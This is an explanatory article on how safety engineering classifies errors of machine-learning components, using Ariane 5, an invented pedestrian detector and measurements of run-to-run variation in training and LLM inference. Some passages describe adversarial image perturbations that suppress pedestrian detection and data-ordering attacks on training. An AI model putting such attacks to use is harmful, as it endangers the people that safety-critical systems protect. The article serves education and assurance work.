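# Non-deterministic behaviour of machine-learning components in the terms of safety engineering

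## The basic terms of safety engineering and machine learning

Safety engineering keeps the risk from a technical system within the level that society tolerates. Risk combines how often a system causes harm with how severe the harm is, so safety is a matter of degree. In machine learning, an algorithm fits a program's behaviour to examples, instead of a programmer specifying it. Engineers now use such software in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and they have to describe its mistakes in terms developed for relays, valves and hand-written code.

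Safety engineers often call machine learning non-deterministic. Strictly, a component is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. Engineers can usually make a trained model deterministic in this sense, but it will still give wrong outputs for some inputs in use. Whether these errors should be called non-deterministic, and how a safety analysis should treat them, depends on what safety engineers mean by "fault", "failure" and "random".

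### From fault to failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of committee work begun in 1980. The service a system delivers is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

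A fault can lie dormant for years until a particular input or condition activates it, causing an error. The error may disappear because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. Otherwise it propagates through the computation until it affects the service the component delivers, and the component fails. That failure is a fault for the larger system, where the same sequence starts again.

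On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The failure began in the inertial reference system, which sends the flight computer data on the rocket's motion and orientation. Its software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767, and the programmers had not protected that conversion against larger values.

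The unprotected conversion was the fault. Ariane 5 flew with a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, and Ladkin (1998) reproduces the finding that this velocity generated the excessive value. That value activated the fault. The conversion went wrong inside the unit (the error), and the unit stopped delivering guidance data (its failure). The missing data was in turn a fault for the rest of the rocket, and the launcher then failed.

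The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault means that somebody has to choose where the chain begins. An investigator could name the conversion as the fault, or the decision to reuse the old software, or a specification that left out the new rocket's trajectory. Terminology also varies across the field. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", which Avižienis and colleagues would call faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, departs further from their usage. It follows a different standard, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error and so reverses the first two links of the chain.

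### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes it, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. The standard divides all failures of safety-related systems into two classes. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition.

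A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint or a dried-out capacitor. "Random" has a narrower meaning here than in statistics. As Ladkin puts it, "It means that your kit breaks." *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove that cause, which is typically a human mistake in a specification or in code.

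Engineers handle the two classes differently. They cannot predict which relay will break on a given day, but a large population of relays breaks at a fairly steady rate, so they assign each part a failure rate. If a sensor fails once in ten million hours of operation, a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year will produce about 40 such failures a year. Engineers combine the parts' rates into a figure for the system. If that figure is too high, they can add a second sensor of the same type, since two pieces of hardware seldom wear out in the same hour.

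An identical spare does not protect against a design fault, because it has the same fault. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, and the same large number caused both to fail. Failures caused by design faults are systematic, and they are not assigned a failure rate. According to the notes to the IEC definitions, systematic failures cannot be accurately predicted because the events that lead to them cannot easily be predicted. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committee decided to include only random failures in the probabilistic analysis.

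The standard requires a rigorous development process to guard against systematic failures. Developers write explicit requirements, review the design and test the code against them, and document all of it, to prevent faults or find them before the product ships. This process had a gap on Ariane 5, where neither the specification of the inertial reference system nor the tests on the equipment included the new trajectory data. When investigators later ran the software in a simulation with the real trajectory, they reproduced the chain of events leading to the failure. This is consistent with an IEC note that simulating the cause of a systematic failure can bring the failure about.

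A safety integrity level is a grade from 1 to 4 that engineers assign to a safety function according to how much risk the function must remove. For a function in continuous use, the rate of dangerous failures must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour at level 1 and below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level 4. The level sets a numerical target only for random hardware failures; it addresses systematic failures by determining how strict the development process must be.

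A systematic failure can occur irregularly. Khlaaf's example in software is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Whether it causes a failure depends on timing down to fractions of a millisecond, and a tester may run the program a thousand times without seeing one. Avižienis and colleagues call faults of this sort elusive, and they think that most of the faults left in large and complex software are like that. From the outside, the resulting failure looks as haphazard as a burnt-out resistor, but it is systematic because changing the code removes it and replacing the circuit board does not. An ISO technical report, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, draws the contrast in terms of probability. Given the right conditions, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1, so the only uncertainty is when those conditions will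 arise.

The 2010 definitions predate the current use of machine learning. The draft third edition of the standard's vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for classes of artificial-intelligence software.

### Training, frozen weights and inference

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour was fitted to data by machine learning. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, developers collect many example inputs and attach the right answer, or label, to each. The input might be a photograph and the label "pedestrian".

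The component itself is a mathematical function, written $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. A modern neural network has millions or billions of them. Training looks for weights that make the function's outputs agree with the labels:

$$\hat{\theta} \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, u_i\big)$$

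Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ examples, $u_i$ is its label, and the loss $L$ is a penalty that grows with the gap between output and label. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that, for a network that finds objects in images, the penalty covers objects that the network misses, labels wrongly or puts in the wrong position. The training algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty. The average rarely reaches zero, and even zero would mean only that the network is correct on the training examples; it would not guarantee a correct output for the next image from the road.

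Once training ends, developers usually freeze the weights, meaning they store the numbers and ship them with the product. Applying the finished function to new inputs is called inference. The processor computes an output by multiplying and adding, and the weights do not change. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of medical devices, describes the trained model as software that other software, the training procedure, has largely generated from data. It concludes that regulators have to examine the training data and procedure as well as the finished model.

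All this describes offline training, where learning stops before the system enters service. A system can also learn online, from data it gathers in operation, so that its weights change during use. It might then label the same image differently on Monday and Friday without breaking the strict definition of determinism, because the weights are part of its internal state. This complicates safety work, because the component in use is no longer the one that engineers tested. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, covers only offline supervised learning, as a reasonable first step towards certification. Petersen and colleagues also exclude continuously learning systems.

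Delseny and colleagues also warn that "error" has a second meaning in machine learning. In learning theory, it is a distance between functions, for instance between the function that training found and the best one it could have found with the same data. In everyday use, an error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. Other parts of the system receive these wrong outputs, so what a machine-learning engineer calls an error is often closer to what a safety engineer calls a failure.

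### A pedestrian detector in a car

In this invented example, a car has a forward-facing camera and a learned component that finds pedestrians in its images. The component's weights are frozen. The camera delivers 30 images a second, and for each person the component finds in an image, it outputs a label ("pedestrian"), a position, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can't be assumed to be a probability just because it looks like one.

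The detector sends its output to a tracking program, which discards every detection with a score below 0.5 and links the rest from image to image, so that a person crossing the street becomes one moving object. The emergency braking function uses these tracks to decide whether the car should brake. If the detector misses a person in a single image, probably no harm follows, because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But if it misses the same person for two seconds while the car is moving at 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels nearly 28 metres in that time.

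Now suppose someone in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and for those two seconds the score never rises above 0.31. The tracker discards all 60 detections and the car does not brake. The camera and processor are working correctly, so this is not a random hardware failure. The only other class in IEC 61508 is systematic failure, so the miss must be one, and it partly behaves like one. If an engineer runs the recorded images through the same detector again, with the computation set up to be repeatable, the detector will miss the person again, much as the simulation of Ariane 5 reproduced the loss of the inertial reference system.

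The rest of the definition is harder to apply. On Ariane 5 an engineer could point to one conversion and protect it, but no single weight in the detector is the wrong one. All the weights together produce the low score, and they were learned from training images that perhaps included too few people in dark coats at dusk. Developers often can't establish the cause with more certainty than that. They can add such images and retrain the detector, but retraining changes the weights for every input, so it may fix this miss and introduce another one at noon.

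The usual safeguard against systematic failures, a rigorous development process, also fits machine learning poorly. Such a process checks a product against its specification, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixel values are a pedestrian. If somebody could, there would be little need for training. The National Academies committee finds that the established safeguards against systematic failures are not generally compatible with machine learning, which does not start from a specification.

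The developers can run the detector on a large set of labelled test images and count the misses. This gives them a failure rate, which the standard uses only for worn-out hardware. The committee contrasts the 5 percent error that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of test images, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image while targets of the second kind are normally per hour, and most wrong outputs endanger nobody. But at 30 images a second, a 5 percent error would produce 5,400 wrong outputs in an hour's drive, and the tracker and the braking function would have to keep practically all of them from causing harm.

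Khlaaf rejects treating such components like hardware. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks that trying to do so draws attention away from the design problems that cause systematic failures. Other engineers attribute the missed pedestrian to a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming that can lead to a hazard even though nothing has broken. There is still dispute over which of the two IEC classes, if either, such insufficiencies belong to.

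## What people mean when they call machine learning non-deterministic

The engineering press often contrasts machine learning with conventional, deterministic software. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026), who works for the software-testing vendor Parasoft, makes the usual claim that classical software returns the same outputs for the same inputs and deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) do not. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) makes the same contrast for cars. According to the article, ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that safety-critical software is deterministic, and a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians breaks that assumption.

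Anyone can check that a frozen network is deterministic by running it twice on the same stored input. If a pedestrian detector gives a saved camera image a score of 0.31 on the first run, it will give 0.31 on the second, because nothing in the computation has changed. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, states as a general rule for aircraft systems that a trained model that does not continue learning in use will always respond the same way to identical inputs. Monzon Diaz (2023), in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*, also calls such models formally deterministic.

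*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) shows that a fixed model with fixed input data can still give different numerical results on different computing platforms, and sometimes even on the same one. But neither press article refers to this effect. Camacho calls machine learning non-deterministic because its outputs are statistical and depend on training data, confidence thresholds and subtle variations in sensor input. Embedded Computing Design's article mentions training data, changes in the kind of input, and situations that nobody saw during development. None of these factors makes a frozen network give different outputs for the same image.

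Conventional software is also less deterministic than this contrast implies. A program with a race condition can return different results for the same input, and Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) point out in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that programs using randomness are older than the internet.

In practice, people use "non-deterministic" for at least six different properties:

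| What the speaker means | Non-deterministic in the strict sense? | Safety activity it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives different outputs | Yes | Repeatable tests |
| Retraining on the same data gives a different model | The training is; the trained model is not | Traceability |
| A tiny change of input changes the output sharply | No | Test coverage |
| The model is right only in a share of cases | No | Pass-or-fail verification |
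| The model changes while in use | No, if the weights count as internal state | Change control |
| Nobody can predict the output without running the model | No | Design review |

### Different outputs for the same input

Suppose an engineer runs a stored image through the detector twice and gets scores of 0.5001 and 0.4999 for the same pedestrian. The tracker discards detections that score below 0.5, so it keeps the pedestrian only the first time. The weights have not changed, so this is non-determinism in the strict sense.

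Such variation makes test results hard to reproduce. After a software update, engineers rerun their old tests and compare the results with the earlier ones. If the detector misses a pedestrian it detected before, they can't conclude that the update caused the miss, because the detector might have missed the pedestrian without the update. They first have to run each test several times to find out how much the results normally vary.

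Variation in a detector's inputs can easily be mistaken for variation in the detector itself. If an engineer parks the car in front of a mannequin and takes a hundred photographs, the detector may well give a hundred different scores, because sensor noise and shifting light make the photographs differ. To find the source of the variation, the engineer can run the detector repeatedly on one stored photograph. If the score stays the same, the detector is deterministic and the variation came from the photographs.

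### Retraining, and what "stochastic" adds

Developers who train the detector twice on the same images will usually get two different models, because training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained each of their setups 100 times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, between runs. Each setup produced a spread of performance values.

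Here the training process is non-deterministic, but the finished component is deterministic. Cooper and colleagues stress that once developers have picked one of the models the process can produce, they have fixed one output for every input. Suppose that, given the image of the person in the dark coat, 60 of 100 retrained detectors find the person and 40 do not. Whether "the detector" finds this person is undetermined until the developers choose a model to ship, and fixed from then on.

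Cooper and colleagues also distinguish non-determinism from stochasticity, though people often use the terms interchangeably. They define non-determinism as a property of processes "for which supplying the same inputs can produce different outputs". A non-deterministic process is stochastic if probability theory can describe its outcomes. Stochastic processes are therefore a proper subset of non-deterministic ones.

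Shuffling the training images is stochastic, because the programmer knows that every order is equally likely and can reason from there. Cooper and colleagues give PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, as an example of non-determinism that isn't stochastic. During training, PyTorch selects the fastest way to run the code on the computer at hand, and nobody has a probability distribution for those selections. Two training runs with the same seed and data can therefore produce different models. Engineers can try to apply probability to this variation, but they have no guarantee that their conclusions are sound.

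This matters for safety because a failure rate is a probability. Developers can train a hundred detectors and estimate how often their procedure yields a poor one, but a new graphics card or library version may change the result in ways the estimate doesn't cover. The line between the two terms seems less sharp than the definitions suggest, because it depends partly on what engineers know and count as an input. Someone who knew and controlled all of PyTorch's choices could list them as inputs, along with the seed, and training would then be deterministic.

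Retraining makes traceability harder. Safety engineers document which requirement addresses each hazard, which part of the product meets that requirement, and the evidence that it does. Training can produce many different sets of weights, and two models that behave alike may differ greatly in structure. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) call this problem instability in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Suppose engineers have identified the part of the network that responds to legs and have used this in their safety assessment. The retrained network may have no such part, and they would have to repeat that work. Developers can archive the exact weights they tested, so they can always identify the model in the car, though they may be unable to reproduce it from the same data.

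### Sensitivity to small changes of input

A frozen detector can give very different outputs for two images that look the same to a person. This is not non-determinism, because the images are different inputs.

Part of the cause is the threshold the tracker uses to turn a continuous score into a yes or a no. If a passing headlight lowers a person's score from 0.51 to 0.49, the tracker drops the person. Cooper and colleagues borrow the word "bumpy" for relationships like this, where a slight variation in the input can cause a large one in the output. Their example is a model that turns personal data into a decision to grant or reject a loan. Conventional software is also bumpy wherever it compares a number with a limit, but a programmer wrote that limit down, so testers know to try values just above and below it. Testers of the detector know the limit on the score, but they don't know which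 images will score close to it.

The score itself can also react strongly to small changes. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3 million numbers. If a small change $\delta$ is added to the image $x$, the score $s$ changes by approximately

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{3{,}000{,}000} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

where $\partial s/\partial x_i$ is how strongly the score reacts to the $i$-th number. Suppose that changing any one number by a single brightness step, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves the score by only one ten-millionth. Random camera noise of one step per number pushes the score up about as often as down, so most of the effects cancel. The typical total is $\sqrt{3{,}000{,}000} \times 10^{-7}$, or about 0.0002. But if an attacker chooses the direction of every step so that all of them lower the score,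 the total is $3{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.3$. A person with a score of 0.7 falls to 0.4 and the tracker discards them, though hardly anyone could tell the two images apart.

Researchers call such a deliberate change an adversarial attack. They measure resistance to it by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within a small fixed limit. According to the National Academies committee, researchers had not raised robust accuracy on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark, much above 70 percent by 2025. So even the best models could be wrong on close to three in ten images, either before any change or after a small one.

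The three-in-ten figure does not apply to ordinary camera noise, which rarely changes pixels in the coordinated way an attack does. But the committee notes that stickers and similar modifications have fooled vision systems in the real world. Dusk or a dirty lens might fall between noise and an attack, because neither is designed to mislead the detector but both shift many pixels in the same direction.

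Input sensitivity makes test coverage harder to achieve. Testers can't try every possible image, so they sample images from across the conditions in which the car will drive and trust that the detector treats similar images similarly. The committee describes this as an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. If that assumption fails, a detector that finds a person in one test photograph may miss the same person in an almost identical one. Mathematical methods can rule this out for some kinds of small change. But the committee finds that these kinds are very restricted and that the methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

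### Being right only in a share of cases

Camacho's remark that the outputs are "statistical" suggests another meaning, that the model is sometimes wrong. Jacobs's master's thesis, *Safety through Machine Learning Applications* (2018), lists wrong predictions and non-deterministic behaviour together as things that general safety standards do not yet include. But a component can make wrong predictions without being non-deterministic, and vice versa.

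Suppose the detector finds 970 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. If engineers run the test again, it will miss the same 30. A device that failed at random 3 percent of the time would also miss about 30 in each run, but on average only about one pedestrian would be missed in both runs. Pai therefore calls the responses of a frozen model systematic, meaning that for any given input the model is either always right or always wrong.

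An imperfect component doesn't fit the usual pass-or-fail verification, where a single wrong value counts as a defect that the programmer must fix. Salay and colleagues observe that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on its test data, and that engineers must assume it will sometimes fail. Engineers must therefore decide what share of misses they can accept. To turn that share into a probability of failure on the road, they need to know which images the car is likely to meet.

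### Learning while in use

A detector that learns online might detect a child on a scooter in a stored image, then miss the same child after four days of motorway traffic. The detector can still be strictly deterministic if its weights count as internal state. The definition by Cooper and colleagues mentions inputs but not internal state, so under it the detector is non-deterministic if the image is the only input.

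A detector that updates itself on the road bypasses change control, which requires engineers to test, approve and record each change before it reaches the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says that its proposed framework prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems. Camacho describes a less strict arrangement for military systems, in which one model does the work while another runs alongside it and learns. The learning model may replace the active one only after it has met defined criteria.

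Freezing a model permanently has its own risks. The National Academies committee points out that many systems will meet kinds of objects missing from their training data, such as a new type of vehicle, and considers it necessary to collect data on these objects and retrain the system. So even if learning in use is banned, the model will change from time to time, but engineers can test each new version before they release it.

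### Unpredictable outputs, and the case for the loose usage

Nobody can work out what score a detector will give a photograph by looking at the photograph and the detector's several million weights, so they have to run the detector. Monzon Diaz therefore describes the output for a new input as unpredictable, despite calling the model formally deterministic.

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable, because predictability depends on what the observer knows. A computer's random-number generator is usually a fixed formula that returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Someone who doesn't know the seed can't guess the next number, so engineers can treat the sequence as random for most purposes.

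Unpredictability hinders design review. A reviewer can read the code of a hand-written braking program and say what it will do at 50 kilometres per hour, but no reviewer could have predicted from the detector's weights that the person in the dark coat would score 0.31. Salay and colleagues assessed the software techniques in ISO 26262 and concluded that a walk-through, a step-by-step peer review of a design, can't be used directly with a neural network because the network isn't transparent.

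The loose usage is easiest to defend here. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts machine learning with "deterministic software" because small disturbances may change the output chaotically and because testers cannot try all conditions or easily reason about correctness. The contrast is wrong if taken literally, but a tester can't predict whether the detector will find the pedestrian in a new image, and would be no worse off if it decided at random. Either way, the tester has to run many images, count the misses and draw a statistical conclusion. Knowing that identical inputs give identical outputs is little help on the road, because camera noise makes practically every image new.

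If a detector is frozen and its computation is repeatable, one run on an image shows the tester what it will output for that image every time. If it misses the pedestrian, engineers can replay the miss while they look for the cause. A device that fails at random might give a different result on the next run. An engineer who took "non-deterministic" literally might install a second copy of the detector as a backup, but the copy would make the same mistakes, so it would help no more than the identical spare unit did on Ariane 5.

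## Why the same data or the same input can give different results

An engineer can reproduce a case where a detector missed a pedestrian only if the detector's computation is repeatable, and with the default settings of common tools it often isn't. Training varies because developers build randomness into it. Both training and inference can also vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions, which can change between runs.

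### Random choices in training

Training starts from random weights. If all the weights in a layer began with the same value, they would all receive the same corrections, and the layer's units would never learn to respond to different things. A large network has many sets of weights that fit the training images about equally well, and the starting weights influence which set training produces.

The order of the images also matters. The program shuffles them before each pass through the data, then trains on small batches of perhaps 32 images rather than on all of them at once. For each batch, it uses the gradient to work out how to change the weights to lower the penalty on that batch, and changes them slightly before going on to the next.

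A model with one weight $\theta$ and two training examples is enough to show the effect. Let the penalties be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$, so that each step with a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way towards 1 or towards 3. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. If the first example comes first, $\theta$ goes to 0.1 and then to 0.39. If the second comes first, $\theta$ goes to 0.3 and then to 0.37. For two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, matrices of second derivatives $H_1$ and $H_2$, and step size $\eta$, the gap between the two orders is approximately

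$$\theta_{1,2} - \theta_{2,1} \;\approx\; \eta^2\,(H_2\, g_1 - H_1\, g_2)$$

In the example this is $0.01 \times (-1 + 3) = 0.02$. The gap is small because it depends on the square of the step size, but training a detector takes many thousands of steps.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes an attack that exploits this order-dependent term. The attacker harms training just by choosing the order in which the program receives the data. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because a second model trained on the same batches is a good enough guide to which orders do damage. Ordinary shuffling would rarely produce such an order.

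Developers add more randomness to stop the network from memorising its training images. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network at each step, and augmentation randomly flips, crops or brightens the images. Both normally stop when training ends.

All these random choices come from a pseudo-random generator, so developers can repeat them by starting it from the same seed, but the resulting models may still differ. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed, reports on MiniGo, a program that learns the board game Go. The number of passes through the data that MiniGo needed to reach a target quality varied considerably, even between runs with the same seed. The paper lists several general causes of such variation, including the automatic selection of routines, the order of floating-point additions and, in large jobs, updates that different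 machines send at irregular times.

### The order of additions

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common double-precision format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. It can't hold 0.1 exactly, for the same reason that a decimal number can't hold one third, and the processor rounds again after every addition. In double precision,

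$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$
$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

In the first line, $0.1 + 0.2$ gives 0.30000000000000004, and the excess carries over into the total. In the second line, $0.2 + 0.3$ rounds to exactly 0.5, so there is no excess. Suppose these three numbers were the last contributions to a pedestrian's score, and the tracker kept only detections scoring above 0.6. It would keep the detection after the first calculation but discard it after the second.

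Such an exact tie is very unlikely with 16 digits, but neural networks often use shorter formats to save memory and time. A popular one, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is about 1.0078; otherwise, each is lost to rounding and the total is 1. The nearest number below 0.5 that BF16 can hold is about 0.498. If the detector used BF16 for its scores, a single rounding in the other direction could lower a person's score from 0.5 to 0.498, and the tracker, with its threshold of 0.5, would drop them.

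The order of additions changes because graphics processors (GPUs), on which most neural networks run, split long sums among many cores. With one technique, atomic addition, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 102 different totals from shuffling the same eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up after each shuffle. The exact sum is zero, and all the totals were extremely close to it.

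Some operations in training still use atomic addition. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025), a study of object recognition, lists atomic addition as a reason training runs differ even with fixed seeds. A difference in the last digit of a sum slightly changes the weights, which changes the next gradient, and over thousands of steps two runs can end up with quite different weights.

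### How far training runs differ

Pham and colleagues published an analysis of variance in training in 2020, which Coakley and Gundersen cite in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each on every combination of 13 kinds of hardware and four sets of software, for 780 results. Changing the hardware or software alone produced an accuracy range of more than 6 percent, although the examples were supposed to be deterministic.

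Accuracy can also vary widely between training runs when the training set is small. In the object-recognition study, 80 training runs of ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an average accuracy of 58 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, roughly one run in 20 would score below 52 or above 64 percent.

Models can show this kind of spread even if none of them is better than the others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that the errors of repeatedly trained networks behave approximately as if they were independent, so much of the spread could be luck with a particular test set. Suppose every retrained pedestrian detector misses 3 percent of people on average, and the test set has 1,000 people. With independent errors, the number of misses has a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{1000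 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 5.4$. One detector might miss 25 people and another 35, though both would miss the same share on the road.

Detectors with the same miss rate can miss different people. If two detectors each miss 30 of the same 1,000 people and have only 10 misses in common, they disagree about 40 people. Researchers call this disagreement churn. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates how it differs from accuracy, which measures only how many decisions are wrong. For safety, churn may matter more than small changes in accuracy, because retraining can make a detector miss people it previously detected, even if its overall accuracy improves.

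Detectors trained with different seeds can disagree more on the road than in the test. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to wide attention. Suppose nearly all the test images show people in daylight. One detector has learned to recognise people mainly by their outline, and another by the contrast between their clothes and the street. Both find 97 percent of the people in the test, but at dusk the second misses a person in a dark coat. The test gives the developers no reason to prefer the first, so which detector goes into the car effectively depends on the seed. Repeating the same test with more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developers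 would have to test at dusk.

### Different outputs from a frozen model

Freezing the weights removes the variation from training, but the order of additions can still change during inference. Most recent measurements of this come from large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a number $y_i$, called a logit, for every possible next token $i$. The program converts these into probabilities:

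$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user can set. If two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 percent at $T = 1$ and 88 percent at $T = 0.5$. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that this draw makes the output non-deterministic by design. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. A pedestrian detector normally makes no random draws.

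A language model's output often varies even at a temperature of zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each test ten times. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it chose the same answer in all ten runs on only 50 of them, and the full text varied between runs on every question. The researchers didn't control the servers that ran the five models, so they could only guess at the cause. But one of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly.

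Thinking Machines attributes the variation in language models' results to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU splits up its sums. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to a more common explanation, that GPU cores finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines disputes this because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical results down to the last bit, and language models normally use no atomic additions when they generate text.

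*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, $a$ to $d$. If the request arrives alone, the GPU splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If three other requests arrive at the same time, there is enough work for each core to take whole requests, and one core computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The same request can therefore give a slightly different result depending on other users' requests. Thinking Machines points out that the server is deterministic if all the simultaneous requests count as its input. A user can't see the other requests, so for the user the server is non-deterministic.

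To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the model used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

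Hardware also makes a difference. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, one model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven decimal digits, the standard deviation was zero. The test is small, so 9 points are fewer than three problems, but on a set of 500 problems, the same model's answers also diverged at some point on over 90 percent of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers.

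*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of GPU. Depending on the model and the task, between 31 and 100 percent of the problems produced different text on at least two of them. One reason is that programs called autotuners time several routines for the same multiplication and keep the fastest, much as PyTorch does in training. In a test of nine typical multiplication sizes, the search selected the same routine on all three GPUs for only three sizes. For one size, repeating the search on the same GPU changed the selection because two routines were almost equally fast.

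### From a rounding difference to a missed pedestrian

A rounding difference changes a language model's choice only if it is larger than the gap between the two most likely tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues examined 2.6 million such choices and found that about 1 percent were close to a tie. Near a tie, the share of choices that can flip is proportional to the size of the rounding difference, so ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer but never rules them out.

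The same reasoning applies to the detector's threshold. Suppose 2 percent of pedestrians have scores spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and two runs on the same image differ by 0.0002, as in the earlier example of 0.5001 and 0.4999. The threshold falls between the two scores for about 2 pedestrians in 10,000. With one pedestrian in every image and 30 images a second, about 22 detections would flip per hour. If engineers reduced the difference to 0.00002, about two would flip per hour.

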